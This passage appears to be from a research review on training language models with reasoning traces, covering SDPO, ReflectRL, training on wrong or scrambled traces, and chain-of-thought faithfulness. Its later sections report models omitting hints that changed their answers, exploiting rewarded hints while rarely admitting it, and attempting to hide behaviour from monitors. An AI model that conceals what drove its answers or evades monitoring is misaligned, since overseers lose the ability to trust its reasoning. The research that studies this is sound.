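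On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models and five kinds of task. SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten combinations, but one of them, chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, accounts for about 70% of the total lead. Without that combination, the average lead is about 1 point.

Those runs lasted five hours each. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, so it may have fitted in more attempts. Extra attempts can't explain the results on LiveCodeBench, where SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts and finished at 48.8%, against 41.2%. But the model was trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, with half of the test cases hidden during training, so this lead doesn't show that it got better at new problems.

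Hübotter and colleagues separated the effects of denser rewards and richer feedback on these programming problems. They averaged the advantages over each attempt, which left one number per attempt, as in GRPO. This version beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so both the richer feedback and the denser rewards contributed.

They also varied what the model saw when it re-scored an attempt.

| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy after training |
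|---|---|
| Results from running the program | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, with a copy of the attempt being scored | 44.5% |

Using only a successful attempt gave 42.6%, slightly above GRPO's final 41.2%, although the two figures come from different points in training. Most of the lead on programming problems therefore depended on the test results. The standard prompt includes those results only when every attempt at the problem failed, so they probably helped most on problems with no successful attempt to pair with a failed one.

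Adding a copy of the failed attempt to the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. When the model re-scores each token of that attempt, it already has the preceding tokens as context, and the full copy made it more likely to repeat the same approach. With the copy in the prompt, 30% of the new programs it wrote gave the same result as the original, compared with 10% without it.

None of these versions replaced the successful attempt with its final answer. That test would be easy to run on the multiple-choice science questions by telling the model only which option is correct. If re-scoring worked as well this way, the model would be learning from the answer and its own knowledge, not from the reasoning that led to it.

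### Practice on a stronger model's failures

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did run an answer-only test in *ReflectRL*. They collected 69,000 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong answer and used them to train smaller models. For each problem, the smaller model made eight attempts. At first, many of its prompts included R1's failed trace and an instruction to find and repair the error. The share of these prompts gradually fell to zero, so by the end the model worked from the question alone. The reward depended only on the final answer throughout.

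With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised GRPO's average over six mathematics tests from 37.0% to 42.4%. More than half of the gain came from Minerva, where accuracy rose from 19.1% to 37.5%, while MATH-500 stayed at 77.2%. The average over three tests outside mathematics rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, mostly because of a multiple-choice science test. GRPO had scored 22.5% on that test, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from writing answers in a format the scorer can read.

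Bi and colleagues tested which parts of a failed trace were useful by varying what the model saw while it solved a problem. The correct opening and the part containing the error each helped, and the two together helped most. The model did worse with only R1's final answer, or with the trace in shuffled order, than with no hint. A trace of similar length from a different problem also lowered accuracy. The shuffled and unrelated traces control for length, which most of the prompt-optimisation studies do not do, and the results show that the model was using the content of the reasoning.

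The answer-only result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer rules out only one possibility and an instruction to repair a solution makes little sense when there is no solution to read. The test also measures success while the model can see the hint, so it doesn't show how well the model would have done on its own after training with bare answers or shuffled traces.

The gain probably also comes from R1's strength. Training on the model's own failed traces helped only a little, and training on a weaker model's failed traces made it worse. A failed trace from R1 usually contains much correct reasoning before the error, so this method is more like learning from a stronger model than learning from one's own mistakes.

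Not counting the work R1 had already done, the number of attempts was the same with and without the traces, so extra sampling by the student does not explain the result. The rewards may have been more informative, though, because a hint from R1 can turn a group of eight failures, which gives GRPO no training signal, into a group with a few successes.

R1's *correct* traces helped early in training, but performance later collapsed as the model drifted far from its starting behaviour. The model can earn the reward by copying the answer from a correct trace, but with a failed trace it still has to solve part of the problem itself.

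### Writing new solutions from contrasting search paths

In *Learning from Contrasts*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train on solutions written after comparing a correct attempt with a wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter model explores many ways of solving a problem through a tree search that spends more effort on promising branches. The researchers select the shortest correct path and a wrong path that the search visited often, reasoning that a tempting mistake is more instructive than a random one. GPT-5 mini finds the step where the two paths diverge, explains the difference, and writes a new solution that avoids the mistake. The researchers keep the new solution if its answer is right.

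Other models learn to imitate these solutions. The table shows DeepSeekMath-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training on 30,000 examples.

| Source of the training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct paths taken directly from the search | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini rewrites a correct path without seeing a wrong one | 47.5% |
| It also sees a wrong path chosen at random | 48.3% |
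| It sees a wrong path that the search visited often | 50.4% |
| The same, comparing only the overall strategies | 48.7% |
| The same, comparing only individual steps | 49.0% |

The second row is an important control because GPT-5 mini is much stronger than the models that learn from it. Its rewriting alone brought no improvement, so the stronger model's style doesn't explain the gain. Adding a tempting wrong path added 2.9 points, and the corresponding difference was 2.5 points with LLaMA3-8B and 2.2 with Mistral-7B. A random wrong path added only 0.8. Liu and colleagues report significance tests against rival methods but not for these ablations, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

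GPT-5 mini's knowledge may still matter in combination with the contrast. A wrong path can prompt it to use that knowledge to explain a common misunderstanding, which a weaker model might not be able to do. Writing comparisons for up to ten pairs per problem also adds computation, although every version in the table used the same kind of search. Denser rewards are not a factor because the final training is plain imitation.

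The paper's abstract describes a 20-fold reduction in training data, from 590,000 examples to 60,000, but those figures give a reduction of just under tenfold. The 20-fold figure fits the 30,000-example version, which averaged 50.4%. Two methods that used 590,000 examples averaged 48.3% and 49.4%.

No version gave GPT-5 mini the wrong path's final answer without its steps. For Ana's problem, such a version would say that a tempting wrong answer is 50. GPT-5 mini could probably infer that the solver forgot the ride home, but on a competition problem with a dozen steps, the wrong number alone would seldom identify the mistake.

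## Training on wrong traces, and whether written steps produce the answer

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten solution only if its answer was right. Developers usually apply the same filter in *distillation*, where a smaller model learns to imitate traces from a stronger one. But researchers have also trained models on traces that are wrong, scrambled or about a different problem. Some of these models improved almost as much as models trained on correct traces, and a few improved more. These results suggest that the filter may matter less than it would if models learned mainly from whether the steps are correct.

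### Search traces from the wrong maze

Programs can't reliably check reasoning written in ordinary language, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used traces that follow exact rules. They trained small models from scratch, with about 380 million parameters, to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training trace lists the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of squares it has found and a closed list of squares it has finished with. It repeatedly picks the open square *n* with the lowest value of

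f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A square three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, has a value of 3 + 6 = 9. A* closes the chosen square, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and continues until it closes the goal.

The checker carries out the operations in a model's trace one by one. It rejects the trace at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a square that isn't on the open list. It also rejects the trace if it leads to a different path from the model's answer.

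Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each training example still had the right path but its trace was a search through a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a path in new mazes of the type it had trained on.

| Training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Paths and correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
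| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did slightly better on mazes without loops and much better on mazes with them. The large lead on mazes with loops recurred in a second pair of models with different random starting weights, where the model trained on swapped traces scored 86.8% and the other scored 64.9%.

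Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. On mazes with loops, 81.1% of their correct answers had a valid trace. Further training with GRPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers with valid traces fell to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, accuracy also rose but the share stayed near 98%, so gains in accuracy don't always reduce the share of valid traces.

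An irrelevant trace could help because any extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Practice writing searches might also teach a new model something general about grids. Replacing the traces with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

The result looks different in a larger, pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops. On new mazes of the same type, it scored 99.7% after training on paths only, 98.0% with swapped traces and 100% with correct ones. On an unfamiliar type with long corridors, the scores were 78.2%, 76.6% and 99.3%. They consider these results largely consistent with the first experiment, but here swapped traces were no better than paths alone, while correct traces added 21 points on the mazes with long corridors. On open, cave-like mazes, however, training on paths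 only did best.

### School arithmetic with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the maze researchers, repeated the test on word problems. The program that generates each problem tracks which quantities depend on which, so it can check every step of a solution. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations. In one version, they shuffled the words in roughly the first 30% of each trace and left the rest intact.

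| Operations needed | Correct traces | First 30% scrambled | Traces from other problems | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 43.5% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the last two models had learned almost nothing about the longest problems. At every problem length, training on swapped traces worked no better than training without traces, and on medium-length problems it worked worse. The benefit of irrelevant traces in the maze experiment therefore does not extend to all tasks.

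The scrambled traces helped, although none of the traces this model wrote passed the checker. A trace can therefore be useful without being a valid solution. But the scrambled part still contains the right names and numbers, and the later steps are in order, so the model had much more to learn from than it did with another problem's trace.

The model trained only on correct traces also gave right answers with invalid traces, especially on problems longer than any in its training. Among its correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. For 352 of the 750 such answers at 23 operations, the checker couldn't parse the trace. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity but gave the same value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. These coincidences are common here because all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. A trace with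 one such slip may still contain most of the calculation that led to the answer.

### Changing the content or the order

Li, Cao and colleagues at Berkeley used a much larger model and ordinary mathematics. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and then on versions altered in either the content of the steps or how they fitted together. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

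| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| (No fine-tuning) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the worked solution | 49.5% |

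The paper gives the first average as 56.7%, but the four scores behind it average 54.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has little effect. Training on traces with wrong answers kept about three quarters of the gain, while shuffling all the steps removed most of it. Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. One of the four tests, AIME, has 30 questions, and three of them account for most of the gap between training on traces with wrong answers and training on traces with right ones.

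The two results for random digits show that content matters. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced with a random one, the original still appears 37% of the time, because it is kept 30% of the time and the replacement matches it another 7%. Each of the other nine digits appears only 7% of the time. The correct digit is still the most likely, so a model trained to predict the next token can learn it. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't learn the correct one, and accuracy collapses.

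Structure and content are also hard to separate. A step that doubles "the previous result" means something different, or nothing, after shuffling.

The last row is the closest test of what a trace adds to a visible solution. Fine-tuning on worked solutions alone left the model worse than before, and 16.8 points below the model trained on full traces. Li and colleagues acknowledge that shorter responses may account for some of that gap. Traces with steps from other problems stayed long and did even more harm, so length can't explain that result.

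### Later experiments with wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found an even smaller loss from training on wrong solutions. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each with thinking off, which produced 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong solutions. Across several model families, training on the wrong solutions gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that training on the correct ones did.

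After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones, so the models did not simply memorise the mistakes. Yu and colleagues infer that the models mainly learn habits, such as dividing a problem into parts and following a derivation through to the end.

These were not paired attempts, however, so the wrong solutions came from harder problems on average, which may have made them better practice.

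*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models often learned more from other models' wrong solutions than from correct solutions written by people. It gives as reasons that a solution with a wrong answer can still consist mostly of correct steps, and that model-written text is easier to learn because it is closer to what the student would write anyway. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), wrong traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 30.7% to 43.8%. With a larger student and teacher, correct traces still produced a higher average than wrong ones, at 53.5% against 50.3%.

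Wrong content did far more damage in an experiment by Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They put realistic mistakes into solutions to GSM8K problems, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated the later lines so that each error carried through. They also varied whether the final answer was right. After training on correct solutions, OLMo-2-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, solved 43.6% of problems at least once in two attempts. When every training solution was corrupt, it solved 13.8% on average. Correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most harm, and wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least.

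GRPO then recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. After training with rewards on the original problems, the model reached about 60% whatever it had imitated first. It did better when Misra and colleagues started with even cruder training data, eight three-line examples with false sums such as 655 + 115 = 26. GRPO then raised it to 69.3%, compared with only 35.0% for GRPO without any examples.

Although the false sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, they showed it the required layout, and the scorer accepted only answers that followed a particular marker. Given 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO alone solved 80.1%, less than ten percentage points behind the others. The examples may therefore have helped mostly by making the model's output more consistent.

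A right answer doesn't guarantee a good training trace either. According to *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), letting the teacher see the answer before writing its trace lowered the student's score by 16.2 points on a 500-problem mathematics test. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the known answer early instead of deriving it. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) finds that some traces continue long after they have established the answer, and that cutting off the excess can improve training.

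### Imitating a trace and reading one

The experiments refute the common assumptions that a trace must be true to be useful in training and that a right answer shows the steps before it are valid. They don't refute the idea that someone can learn from reading a trace, because they all train a model to produce similar text. A rule extractor instead looks for a mistake in the trace and writes advice about it. Training on a trace of a search through the wrong maze might still give a new model useful practice, but the extractor couldn't use that trace to find out why an attempt failed. When Bi and colleagues gave a model a trace from an unrelated problem as a hint, the model did worse than with no hint.

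These results also don't show that the contents of a trace are irrelevant to the model that writes it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from training traces for multiplication and similar tasks. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that the written steps mainly store intermediate results and that the words around them matter little. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues more generally that a trace is working memory for a calculation and only incidentally an explanation in English. If so, a reader may find the right numbers in a trace but misunderstand how the model used them.

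Traces that are useful for training can be hard for people to interpret. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), long traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the best question-answering models, but people rated them the least interpretable of the types tested and scored the mental effort of following them at 4.59 out of 5. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that distillation made medical models more accurate but raised the share of factual errors in steps that propose or compare diagnoses from 31.1% to 61.8%. An extractor that treated those steps as medical knowledge would write bad advice, even if it used only traces with correct answers.

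### Do models mention what influenced them?

A trace can be valid without being faithful. If a model reaches an answer one way and then writes a different, correct derivation, every step passes a check, but the trace doesn't show what led to the answer. A trace with a mistake is still faithful if the model relied on the mistaken step.

Researchers can't directly observe why a model chose an answer, so they introduce a possible reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check the trace for any acknowledgment of the hint.

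In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. In another experiment, models rewarded through reinforcement learning for exploiting hints mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

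Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged some kinds of hints much less often than others, with rates of 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that invited the model to be consistent with an earlier answer.

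The percentages depend on who or what judges the traces. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 changed answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones may behave differently. Puduppully and colleagues cite newer evaluations by Guan and colleagues (2026), who found that traces from most current frontier models are fairly but not perfectly useful for monitoring.

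One of Young's comparisons supports reading traces. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of visible answers. A keyword match doesn't prove that the model admitted being influenced by the hint, but the gap is large. Even an incomplete trace can contain information, missing from the final response, about what caused the answer.

In the tests above, the hint is in the question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers instead put the hint at the start of the model's own trace and let the model continue. The question stays the same, so they can attribute a change in the answer to the inserted text. They then ask the model why its answer changed. They find that written reasoning affects the answer, but the model's later explanation can omit it.

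### A useful rule with a false explanation

Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one may not show why their outcomes differed, because the traces may be incomplete and both omit the cause.

Suppose a model solves Ana's cycling problem because it immediately recognises the type of question, and the successful trace happens to list each leg of the journey. The extractor wrongly attributes the right answer to the list and writes a rule to list every leg. The rule still changes the prompt for later attempts, and on some of them it may stop the model from leaving out the ride home.

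Researchers can measure that benefit without assuming anything about the traces by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the rule on held-out questions, which were not used to write or choose the rule. If the rule reliably improves accuracy, it is worth using on similar questions, regardless of how the extractor arrived at it.

Passing the test shows that the rule works, but not why the original attempt succeeded. The reason matters to anyone who wants to shorten the rule, use it with another model or repair the code around the model, because each of these depends on which part of the rule makes it effective. Resampling can directly test a step's effect on the attempt. Giving the extractor traces from an unrelated problem would take less compute and would show whether its rules depend on a diagnosis of the failure at all.

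### Problems that need written steps

Hint experiments may exaggerate how unreliable traces are, because a model can pick the option a hint points to without reasoning, and then write anything. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), whose work Puduppully and colleagues discuss, argue that written steps are harder to fake when the model needs them to solve the task. They found that models struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor on such tasks.

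The reason is that a language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited chain of dependent calculations before it writes something down. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. A long enough calculation therefore has to be written out in steps. Meaningless filler adds computation but doesn't carry results forward in the same way. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment in which filler worked nearly as well as real steps on a task whose parts a model can do in parallel, but did not replace steps that depend on earlier ones.

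Their own results fit this account. On problems with four operations, the models got every answer right whether they were trained on correct traces, irrelevant traces or none. By 15 operations, the model trained on correct traces was more than 70 points ahead of the other two. On the mazes, however, Qwen3-8B learned to solve the familiar type almost perfectly from paths alone, so a model of that size evidently didn't need written steps there.

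A trace can contain errors even when the model needs it to reach the answer. The share of correct answers with invalid traces was highest on the longest problems, where the model most needed a trace. When a model needs the trace, its answer is more likely to depend on something in it, but a reader can't infer from this which lines matter or whether they are right.

Trace-level feedback should therefore be more trustworthy on problems that a model can't solve without writing out steps. The improvements that Faisal and colleagues collected roughly meet this condition, since the student succeeded only with thinking on. Researchers could test this prediction by repeating the attempts many times with thinking on and off to identify the problems that need written steps, then withholding the traces separately for those problems and for the rest.

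Training that rewards or penalises the content of traces can also make them a less accurate record of a model's reasoning, because the model may learn to write more acceptable steps without changing how it reaches its answers.
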